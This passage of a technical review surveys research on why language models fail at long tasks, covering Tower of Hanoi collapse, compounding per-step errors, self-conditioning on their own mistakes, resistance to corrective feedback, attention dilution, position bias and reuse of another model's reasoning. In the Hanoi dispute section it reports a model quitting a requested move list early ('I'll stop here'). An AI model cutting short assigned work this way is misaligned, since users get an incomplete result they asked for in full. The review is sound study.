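The shortest reasoning limit raised accuracy by 22 points on the altered problems and lowered it by 44 on the originals. Some of the originals may have been in the model's training data, which would make them easier to recognize and solve. Even so, the gain from longer reasoning on the originals is large, and a user who doesn't know which kind of problem will come up would do better to let the model reason longer.

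Other results also favor reasoning on difficult tasks. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that without reasoning, GPT-4o scored only 42% on a set of hard maths questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%. Across many prompts, accuracy depended mainly on the length of the reasoning, regardless of whether the models wrote it in bullet points, in numbers alone or in Chinese. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* also reports significant gains on complex problems, but finds that excessively long reasoning does harm in certain domains.

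The models that Gema, Fu, Li and Jang tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer models, such as GPT-5.5, reason much more briefly. Training may partly explain this. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct sums, its solutions gradually converged on five steps, the length at which it was most accurate.

Shorter traces leave a model less room to second-guess what it was told, but it can still override a condition by dismissing it as a typo in one sentence. Two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2 Thinking, also still wrote very long traces on olympiad problems.

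## Do models follow a correct method or correction that they are given?

A model with a correct method in its prompt usually follows it for a while and then makes a mistake. A model that gets a correction usually improves, but it sometimes repeats the answer it was just told is wrong. Small errors add up over any long task, so neither failure is good evidence of overload by itself. An error rate that rises during the task would be better evidence, and some models show one, largely because their earlier mistakes are still in the context window.

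### A puzzle with the solution supplied

The best-known experiment uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and checked every move with a simulator. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but most models failed almost every time by eight or nine, which the researchers call a collapse. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limits.

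The researchers then added the standard algorithm to the prompt. To move a stack, the model should move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the rest on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised the researchers, since carrying out a method ought to be easier than discovering one.

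The models may have already known the algorithm, in which case supplying it gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over one piece of the other colour. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But that algorithm only describes a search, in which the model tries each legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify the right moves, so a model that followed it would still have to find the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow a method.

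### The dispute

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the experiment's design caused the failures. One objection is clearly correct. The River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The researchers had counted these cases as failures and have since dropped them, but they note that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

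A second objection is that the longest solutions don't fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. However, the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped deliberately, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would explain an unfinished list of moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50, so the models were making mistakes whether or not they also stopped early.

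Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a long list offers more chances for a bad choice. But when the researchers made DeepSeek R1 always choose its most likely token, it failed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the usual randomness.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though the test had few trials. Lawsen takes this as proof that their reasoning was intact. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a program bypasses the step-by-step reasoning they wanted to measure. Asking for a program makes sense when the goal is just to solve the puzzle. But the result also clarifies the original finding, because models that could write out the method exactly still failed to carry it out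 step by step.

### Retests with a more explicit method

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a rule that leaves even less to work out. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 4 is 100 in binary, for example, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still collapsed when they were asked for many moves.

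In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the optimal strategy for Hanoi and for Checker Jumping in the prompt, and included a newer model, GPT-5.2. To see where the errors occurred, they had models do each step in a separate request containing only the instructions and the current position. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step. On Checker Jumping, there were almost no errors on most steps, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time on the larger puzzles.

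A long history can't have caused those errors, because the model had no history to read. The hard steps also differed from model to model, which suggests gaps in what each model had learned. In a single long answer, a gap like this would look the same as overload, since the model would make many correct moves and then fail.

### How small errors add up

The chance of getting n independent steps right in a row is p^n, where p is the accuracy per step.

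| Accuracy per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | Steps with a 50% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete a task about ten times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would be barely noticeable in a test of single steps, but it would take a model from usually failing a 100-step task to usually completing it.

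A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk Hanoi puzzles, 8% of eight-disk ones and practically none with ten disks, so small errors alone could produce a collapse in accuracy. They may also explain a result that puzzled Shojaee and colleagues, who saw models fail within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but get past 100 on a 10-disk one. With a constant 1% error rate per move, 39% of attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get past 100, whatever the number of disks. This could account for differences between individual attempts, but a consistent gap between the averages would need another explanation.

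A constant error rate doesn't fit everything. Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, which is better than 73%, and then failed more abruptly than the formula predicts. Raju and Netrapalli also found that a constant rate fits their results badly. They propose that small errors in attention add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In one simple version of their formula, accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)), where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. Here are the two predictions for a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps:

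| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

The second curve stays near 100% for longer and then drops, much like the Hanoi scores. The full formula, which has two adjustable numbers, fitted three models well on most of the eight kinds of task tested. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the researchers made the model add by a fixed method.

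A good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause. If it is, these failures are closer to overload than simple compounding would be, because the amount of material would itself make the model less reliable. Raju and Netrapalli also reduced the errors without shortening the task. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number before multiplying, it did better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt.

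### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task where the prompt supplies both the plan and the necessary facts, so any failure is in carrying out the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

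Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A constant error rate would have produced the same result only if accuracy were about 95% on every turn, including the first.

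Either the growing input or the models' own mistakes might have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers they wrote and varied how many were wrong, while the history stayed about the same length. They also scored each update separately, so a model could still get credit for adding correctly to a wrong total.

The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at that turn when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

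The effect can also help a model. Pushkin and Abbé found that when GPT-5.2 got the first of eight steps right, it tended to get the later ones right too, even steps that it failed when it had to start from them.

Wrong totals in the history affect the model's answer to an unchanged problem, which is the kind of effect the basic test for overload is meant to detect. But "overload" describes this poorly, because wrong totals don't make the history longer or more complicated than correct ones do. The model seems to be imitating its own earlier answers.

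With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, or the models may benefit because the system deletes each turn's trace before the next, so they reason about every turn afresh. Consistent with the second explanation, removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning. Telling these models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

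Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. These are the longest sums that four reasoning models got right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Accuracy per step, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
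| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.8% |

GPT-5 could do 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 points. However, these totals don't show how many steps a model can manage in general, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

### Is there a limit of 19 to 31 steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that the way attention works stops models from reliably tracking an exact state beyond 19 to 31 steps, whatever their training, and that longer tasks need software tools. Their evidence doesn't support a general limit.

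In the paper's main test, the model gets a scrambled list such as 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 and must find the shortest series of swaps that sorts it. The "horizon" is the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time, which was 22 for GPT-4o and 31 for o3-mini. The 50% cut-off is arbitrary. By the paper's formula, GPT-4o's error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step, with no abrupt change at step 22. Its horizon would be about 9 steps for 80% success and 51 for 10%. Constant per-step accuracies of 96.4% for GPT-4o and 97.8% for o3-mini would give similar halfway points, at 19 and 31 steps.

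The same models get much further on other tasks. DeepSeek R1 has a horizon of 29 here, but it completed more than 100 steps in Sinha and colleagues' test. Reasoning models also solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves. These tasks may well be easier, but the limit varies too much between tasks to be a general one.

The swap puzzles also test how well the model chooses swaps, not just how well it keeps track of the order. In the paper's main example of a tracking error, a model correctly swaps the second and third items of 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 to get 1, 4, 3, 2, 5. The same step appears in the paper's example of an optimal solution used for training.

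The rules are unclear too. The paper describes swaps between neighbouring items, but the move it recommends in that example swaps items that aren't neighbours. If any two items can change places, a list of 16 never needs more than 15 swaps, so the longer puzzles in the test couldn't exist.

The paper's figures of 19 to 31 for the limit come from the measured scores, not from its theoretical argument. In that argument, the paper estimates that GPT-4o's attention could distinguish about 2^11,275 states, while the example puzzle needs only about 2^2,212.

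Guo and colleagues say that further training barely helped, and they take this as a sign of a built-in limit. They say they trained only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 examples, but a results table lists trained scores for all 12 models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.5. They also argue that the architecture must be responsible because different models tend to fail on the same puzzles. However, Pushkin and Abbé found that each model has its own hard steps, which is evidence against treating shared failures as a general rule.

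Access to a tool raised accuracy from 24–42% to 86–94%, but the tool was a program that solves the puzzle exactly. The Hanoi program showed that using a program for long, exact calculations is good advice, and that advice doesn't depend on a fixed number of steps. The paper calls its ranges "regime indicators rather than exact per-model constants", a more defensible claim than the one in its title.

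### Corrections that don't work

A correction should be easier to use than a whole method because it points to a particular mistake. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use corrections when conditions are favourable. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer, and the full solution where available, but wasn't allowed to reveal the answer. The original model could then try again, up to ten attempts in all, with its earlier attempts and all the feedback in the prompt.

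The explanations helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off, usually after two to four rounds, and none reached the accuracy it could have had by using all the good feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

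Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds of feedback. In 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the test and whether Claude's reasoning was switched on, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude hadn't used it properly. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. Most of the other errors came from poor feedback.

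Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but the term covers two different problems. A model may resist the correction, or it may accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly, as can happen on a hard maths question. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of resistance. A model that picked a new option each time would answer a four-option MMLU question correctly by its fourth attempt, but models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

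Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor the familiarity of the topic predicted which errors would persist. The number of reasoning steps in the problem hardly mattered, though it should have if long problems were overloading the models. Different models got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short.

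One possible cause is that the prompt kept all the earlier wrong answers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports this kind of effect in six small models that operate software by writing commands. When a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same command again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the command in the transcript, whatever message followed it. In one test the error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the faulty command again.

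Copying probably doesn't fully explain why the larger models levelled off. Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from their own mistakes in the adding task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also levelled off with its reasoning switched on. Keeping the latest explanation in the prompt and deleting the failed attempts would test this directly.

The problem persists in *Seq@K* (late 2026), which reports that some models respond to feedback on their code by resubmitting identical code, with DeepSeek and Qwen models more likely to do so. Other revisions change something but leave the reported fault in place. Even revisions that address all the feedback often fail, because fixing one fault breaks a requirement that the previous attempt had met. Repeating the correction wouldn't help then, because the model has already followed it. Someone has to check the revised answer against all the original requirements,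 including those the feedback didn't mention.

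## What inside the model could cause these failures?

These failures probably have several causes. Attention may spread too thinly over a long text. The model's design gives the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle, similar items compete with one another, and training can leave a model with unhelpful habits. Competition between similar items accounts for more of the measured failures than thinly spread attention, which accounts for surprisingly few, even though it is the most intuitive explanation and the arithmetic behind it is sound.

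### How attention thins out

To decide how much attention to give each token, a model first computes a score for it, which is higher if the token looks more relevant to the one it is processing. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into the attention weights. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, the weight of token i is:

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here e is about 2.718, so each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. Even an irrelevant token adds a little to the bottom of the fraction, because e raised to any power is more than zero. As the text grows, so does the bottom of the fraction, and the important token's weight falls. This effect is dilution, which *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) calls "attention fading".

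If the important token scores exactly 10 points more than each of the others, its weight in a text of n tokens is about 22,026 / (22,026 + n − 1), since e^10 ≈ 22,026.

| Tokens in the text | Weight with a 10-point lead | Lead needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 12.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

In the last column, a text a thousand times longer needs a lead only 7 points larger, and a model can learn to produce larger leads. A model also computes many of these averages at once, and may need only one of them to pick out the token. So dilution doesn't set a fixed limit on how much text a model can use.

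### Sharpening attention as the text grows

As a remedy, Nakanishi multiplies every score by s × log n, where s is a number the model learns. The log n came from an experiment in which a small model learned a multiplier for each text length, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

In the example above, suppose s is set so that the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens. At a million tokens the multiplier is 2, so the lead grows from 10 points to 20 and the weight is 0.998, compared with 0.02 without the multiplier. This works only for a token whose original lead is more than 1/s, which is 6.9 points here. With a lead of 5 points, the weight would still fall from 0.13 at 1,000 tokens to 0.02 at a million.

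Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then gave them a needle test, which required recalling a seven-digit number linked to a city. The model with scaled attention still recalled the number fairly reliably in texts about ten times longer than its training texts. The ordinary model failed beyond short texts, and at 8,000 tokens it gave the number almost no attention. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit of scaling. To prepare the models for longer texts, Nakanishi also changed a setting in the position encoding, the part of a model that represents where tokens are, and this made the ordinary model worse even on short texts. Scaling helped much less when it was added to a model that had already finished its main training.

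*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that the same scaling helped with almost every position encoding it tested. Some encodings still did much better than others, so dilution wasn't the only obstacle to using longer texts. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, mentions an alternative that adjusts the sharpness of attention for each query instead of according to length.

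An older experiment suggests that dilution matters when inputs are longer than those a model trained on. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) also multiplied scores by log n, and tested the change on translation. It helped significantly when the model had trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and was tested on longer ones, but made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. Presumably a model learns score leads that are large enough for the lengths it trains on, but not for longer ones.

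### Why the ends of a text have more influence

Dilution affects all positions equally, so it can't explain why the models of 2023 did worst with information in the middle. One possible cause is the causal mask, the rule that stops each token from attending to later ones. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this rule favors the start of a text, because an early token can influence the last one both directly and through every token in between.

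A three-token text is enough to show the effect. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. In the first layer, the last token takes a third of its information from each position. In the next layer it averages the three positions again, but half of the middle token's representation now comes from the first token. The table shows how much of the last token's final representation comes from each position.

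| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers, each keeping half of the old representation | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even if attention is uneven, as long as the model's internal numbers stay within certain bounds. This predicts a preference only for the start, but many of the 2023 models also did well with information at the end.

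Position encodings have the opposite effect, shifting influence toward the end of the text. One type subtracts a penalty m from a token's score for every token of distance. In a model with t layers, the most influential position is then about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With 30 layers, that is 285 tokens back for a penalty of 0.1 and 46 for a penalty of 0.5. This still produces a single peak rather than a U-shape with high influence at both ends.

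The theorem leaves out residual connections. In a real model, each layer adds its result to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so part of the last token's representation passes directly to the output. The bottom row of the table includes residual connections, and its values form a small U shape.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested this explanation on trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer relied on attention and how much it carried over, and used this to predict each position's influence on the next token. They measured the actual influence by calculating how strongly a tiny change at each position would alter the model's output. They compared the two by calculating how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn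 the prediction into the measurement. When the prediction left out residual connections, this distance was 62% of the text's length. With the measured values it was 9%, averaged over 30 combinations of model and text collection. Assuming that every layer keeps half, as in the small example, gave 60%, because over dozens of layers that mixture also shifts influence toward the first token.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found the U-shape in untrained networks with random weights. Removing the position encoding made almost no difference. In a small Qwen model, the most influential positions had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times as much afterwards. Chowdhury describes retrieval from the middle as "structurally hostile" under standard training.

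That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because both papers measured influence rather than correct answers. Average influence over ordinary text shows what a model relies on by default, not whether it can retrieve a sentence from the middle when a question requires it. By 2025, newer models could do that on simple questions. Chowdhury accepts that training might overcome the bias, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval for future work. One result from 2023 does fit the theory well. Flan-UL2 had very little position bias, and it has a component without a causal mask.

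Training data can also produce the U-shape. Wu and colleagues trained tiny networks to find which of eight items matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks mostly favored the start. When it was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to do well at both ends and badly in the middle. A language model could learn the same preference from documents that put their main points in the introduction and conclusion, so the model's design and training may both contribute.

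### How quickly a prompt fades

Instructions often come at the start of a long exchange. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long their influence lasts in small models. The title compares a prompt to matter that collapses into a black hole and leaves almost no trace visible from outside.

Xiang took pairs of prompts, such as one saying it was raining in Paris and one saying it was snowing, and followed both with the same passage written by a person. Xiang then compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that represent the current token, at various distances from the prompt. Because the passage is identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset, and averaged it over several passages to isolate the part that didn't depend on the passage.

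The offset shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. If attention were spread evenly and the prompt acted only directly, α would be about 1, because a fixed-length prompt's share of the text shrinks as 1/t. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7, which would leave 5% to 10% of the offset at 16 tokens still present at 1,024 tokens. Untrained models had an α of about 0.2 to 0.5, which would leave 13% to 44%.

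Surprisingly, training makes the prompt fade faster. In untrained models, tokens after the prompt pick up some information about it and pass it on to later tokens, and training weakens this process early on. The rate of fading hardly depended on how much the prompts differed. In a late layer of one trained model, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed by a single word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

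Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually shrink about as fast as 1/t, apart from some logarithmic factors. The slower rates in the trained models don't contradict this, because the proof's upper limit on the offset is too loose to be informative at the lengths measured. The limit contains e raised to the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of a trained model, that gap was typically 17 or 18, which makes this factor more than 10 million. For a prompt of 28 tokens, the limit would become informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens, and the measurements stopped at about 2,000.

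The best evidence that dilution causes the fading is an experiment that counteracted the dilution. Xiang raised the scores of the prompt's tokens by the amount that would cancel dilution if attention were spread evenly. In a late layer of a trained model, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage lowered α only to 0.53.

However, the fading may not be a fault. The passages came from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with the prompts, so a good model should have paid the prompts little attention. The boost made the model worse at predicting the passage. The models were also small (160 million to 1.5 billion parameters), and a larger model might keep a much stronger trace of an instruction that its task still depends on.

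Xiang also tested a real instruction, to answer only in French. With a half-strength boost, the share of a small Qwen model's outputs that were entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. But in a somewhat larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, so extra attention to the instruction helped whether or not it was designed to cancel dilution. The extra attention also made the larger model more likely to begin writing about the instruction itself.

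Xiang's results are a reason to be cautious about studies that explain errors by measuring attention. Some tokens, often the first in a text, attract a lot of attention while carrying little information. After training, the amount of attention on the prompt was a poor guide to how much of the prompt's influence remained. The same problem could affect the earlier findings that models gave rules less attention after reasoning, or gave irrelevant details more attention before a wrong answer.

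### Similar items compete

The softmax formula also shows why a similar item can do far more harm than an irrelevant one. In the 1,000-token text from the first example, the right token has a weight of 0.96. If ten of the other tokens score only one point less than the right one, each takes as much weight as about 8,100 irrelevant tokens, and the right token's weight falls to 0.21. It would take more than 80,000 tokens of irrelevant text to lower the weight that far.

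The formula can also produce the steady decline that Wang and Sun found when they asked for the latest value of a key that had changed many times. If the current value scores 3 points higher than each outdated one, and we ignore the rest of the text, it gets 67% of the weight against 10 outdated values, 50% against 20 and 33% against 40. Each doubling lowers the weight by about 17 percentage points. In Wang and Sun's results, each doubling of the number of updates also lowered accuracy by a roughly constant amount. This is only an illustration, since a weight isn't an accuracy and a real model has many layers.

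With few updates, wrong answers tended to be values from just before the current one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the text, and eventually many were values that had never appeared. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of many similar values might resemble one that never appeared, though Wang and Sun didn't test this. Marking the earlier values as outdated, or telling the models to forget them, helped very little.

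Longer values were harder too. When each value was ten words joined together, every model scored below 40%. Wang and Sun interpret this as a heavier load on the same limited resource. A simpler possibility is that small errors add up over a longer value, as they do over a longer task.

Their fixed-length experiment is harder to explain away. The text always contained the same number of updates to 46 keys, but the researchers varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when asked for two keys and scored below 5% when asked for all 46. The score was the share of requested values that were correct, so one mistake didn't make the whole answer count as wrong.

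Competition between old and new values doesn't predict this result, because each key had the same number of outdated values however many keys the model had to report. The prompt named the relevant keys before the updates began, so a model with two keys to follow may have been able to pick out their values as it read. When it had to report 46 keys, all of them were relevant. This result is among those that most resemble overload in the everyday sense, because the model had more to keep track of in almost the same text. A useful follow-up would be to name all 46 keys at the start but ask for only one at the end. Low accuracy would suggest that the problem arises during reading, and high accuracy that it arises when the model has to write many answers.

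### Habits learned in training

In some failures, the model seems able to do the right thing but tends not to. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text made models check their work less. Dilution is a poor explanation for this, because a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning. On an olympiad problem, those tokens would have made up only 1% or 2% of the model's context by the time it was deciding whether to check its answer.

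A learned habit fits the results better. For example, a model may have seen shorter answers in training when a question was one part of a longer exchange. That origin is speculative, but training can change the habit. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model to keep its traces close to their normal length, though they don't identify a mechanism inside the model.

Some models make more mistakes after a history of mistakes. This also looks like a habit, since wrong answers in the history cause no more dilution than correct ones.

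"Habit" is a useful explanation only if it predicts something, such as that further training will remove the failure while the input and the architecture stay the same. Otherwise, it could easily become a label for anything that the other explanations don't cover. In the experiment with the small model, further training corrected the length of reasoning but did not fully correct accuracy, which irrelevant text still lowered.

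### Telling the causes apart

The four causes make different predictions about what should make a failure worse and what should fix it:

| Cause | What should make it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Any extra text the model can attend to | Sharper attention, or hiding the extra text |
| Position bias | Moving the information to the middle | Moving it to the start or end |
| Interference | Similar items, even in a short text | Removing the similar items |
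| Learned habit | Cues that trigger the habit, even brief ones | Different training |

Masking text from attention tests dilution directly, because a masked token adds nothing to the softmax denominator. Du and colleagues masked 30,000 tokens of filler, and the two small models they tested still lost at least 7.9% on every task. Dilution can't have caused those losses, but masking leaves an unfamiliar gap in the position numbers, which may have caused some of them.

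The simple lookup that Liu tested with visible filler is better evidence about dilution. The small model found nearly every answer even with all 32,000 tokens of neutral text competing for attention. Dilution evidently did little harm at that length, for a fact that closely matches the question. Similar statements in the same space did a lot of harm, as interference predicts.

Dilution may matter more in reasoning problems than in lookups. When a model has to combine several facts, it may give each one a smaller lead in attention than it would give the single answer to a lookup, and a smaller lead leaves less margin as the text grows. Dilution could therefore have contributed to the losses that Du and colleagues found when they placed essays between the evidence and the question. This could be tested directly by giving their problems to two models that differ only in whether attention sharpens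 with length.

How much later text draws attention away from the prompt may also depend on the text's coherence, not only its length. In the deep layers of trained models, the prompt faded more slowly when Xiang put the sentences after it in random order. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model relevant recent material to attend to instead of the prompt, and that disconnected sentences draw less attention away. Xiang hasn't tested this explanation, but it would also account for Chroma's puzzling finding that shuffling the background text makes a needle easier to find.

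## Can one model use another model's reasoning?

A weaker model that gets a stronger model's complete reasoning trace usually answers about as well as the stronger model, often by copying an answer already in the trace. Weaker models can also finish an incomplete trace, but mostly on problems close to those they can solve alone. They are much worse at detecting when the reasoning they are given is wrong.

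The model that writes the reasoning trace is the provider, and the model that gets it is the receiver. Suppose a provider adds up the numbers from 1 to 100. It pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, finds that each pair makes 101, counts 50 pairs and writes 5,050. A receiver with the whole trace can copy 5,050 without following any of the steps. If the trace stops at "50 pairs", the receiver has to multiply 50 by 101 itself. If somebody changes 50 to 49, a receiver that understands the method should point out the error. A correct answer to the original problem doesn't show whether the receiver can continue a partial trace or catch an error, or can only copy the answer.

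### What a complete trace gives away

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three providers and four weaker receivers on AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. AIME is a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions with ten options each. In ZebraLogic, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of several houses and what else is true of each house. On AIME, the providers scored 70% to 84% alone, and the receivers scored 16% to 46%.

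Each provider wrote one trace per problem. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts of similar length and gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. A trace cut off before its end is called a prefix. In one mode the receiver had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning first. The receiver made five attempts each time, and the researchers used its most common answer as its final answer.

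With complete traces, the receivers' accuracy differed from the provider's by an average of 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Some of the ZebraLogic gap came from answers in the wrong format. Small gaps alone don't show that the receivers understood the reasoning, because a receiver that copied every one of the provider's answers, including the wrong ones, would have a gap of zero.

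The prefixes help distinguish copying an answer from continuing the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compared the point of answer leakage, where the correct answer first appears in the trace, with the point where the receiver first got the problem right. They counted only cases where the provider was correct and the receiver succeeded at least once. On AIME, when receivers answered immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after leakage. When they could reason further, 88.1% came before leakage.

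So receivers that had to answer AIME problems immediately mostly depended on finding the answer in the trace. All four improved at nearly the same points despite large differences in ability, as you would expect if they were copying the answer.

The leakage test is crude because it counts any appearance of the correct number in the trace as leakage. If the answer is 25 and the problem involves a side of length 25, the test will detect leakage too early. That would make immediate answers look more like copying than they are and hide some successes that came from further reasoning.

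### Knowledge and half-finished puzzles

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace had stated the answer. The receivers' scores already differed with no trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until late in the trace. This suggests that the receivers were using their own knowledge of the subject. Luck also helps on a multiple-choice test, since a receiver that changes its guess from one prefix to the next gets several chances to pick the right letter.

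Each ZebraLogic answer is a whole table of facts, so the share of entries revealed is a finer measure than whether the complete solution has appeared. In 40.1% of first correct immediate answers, the complete solution had not yet appeared in the trace. But when receivers first succeeded in this mode, they had already seen 82.8% of its entries on average. The rest may have been easy to fill in. For example, if the trace has assigned three of four pets to different houses, the fourth pet must belong in the remaining house.

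When the receivers could continue reasoning, they had seen an average of 37.7% of the entries at their first success, so they had worked out or correctly guessed more than half the table. In this mode, 77.1% of first successes came before the complete solution appeared.

### Help that comes before the answer

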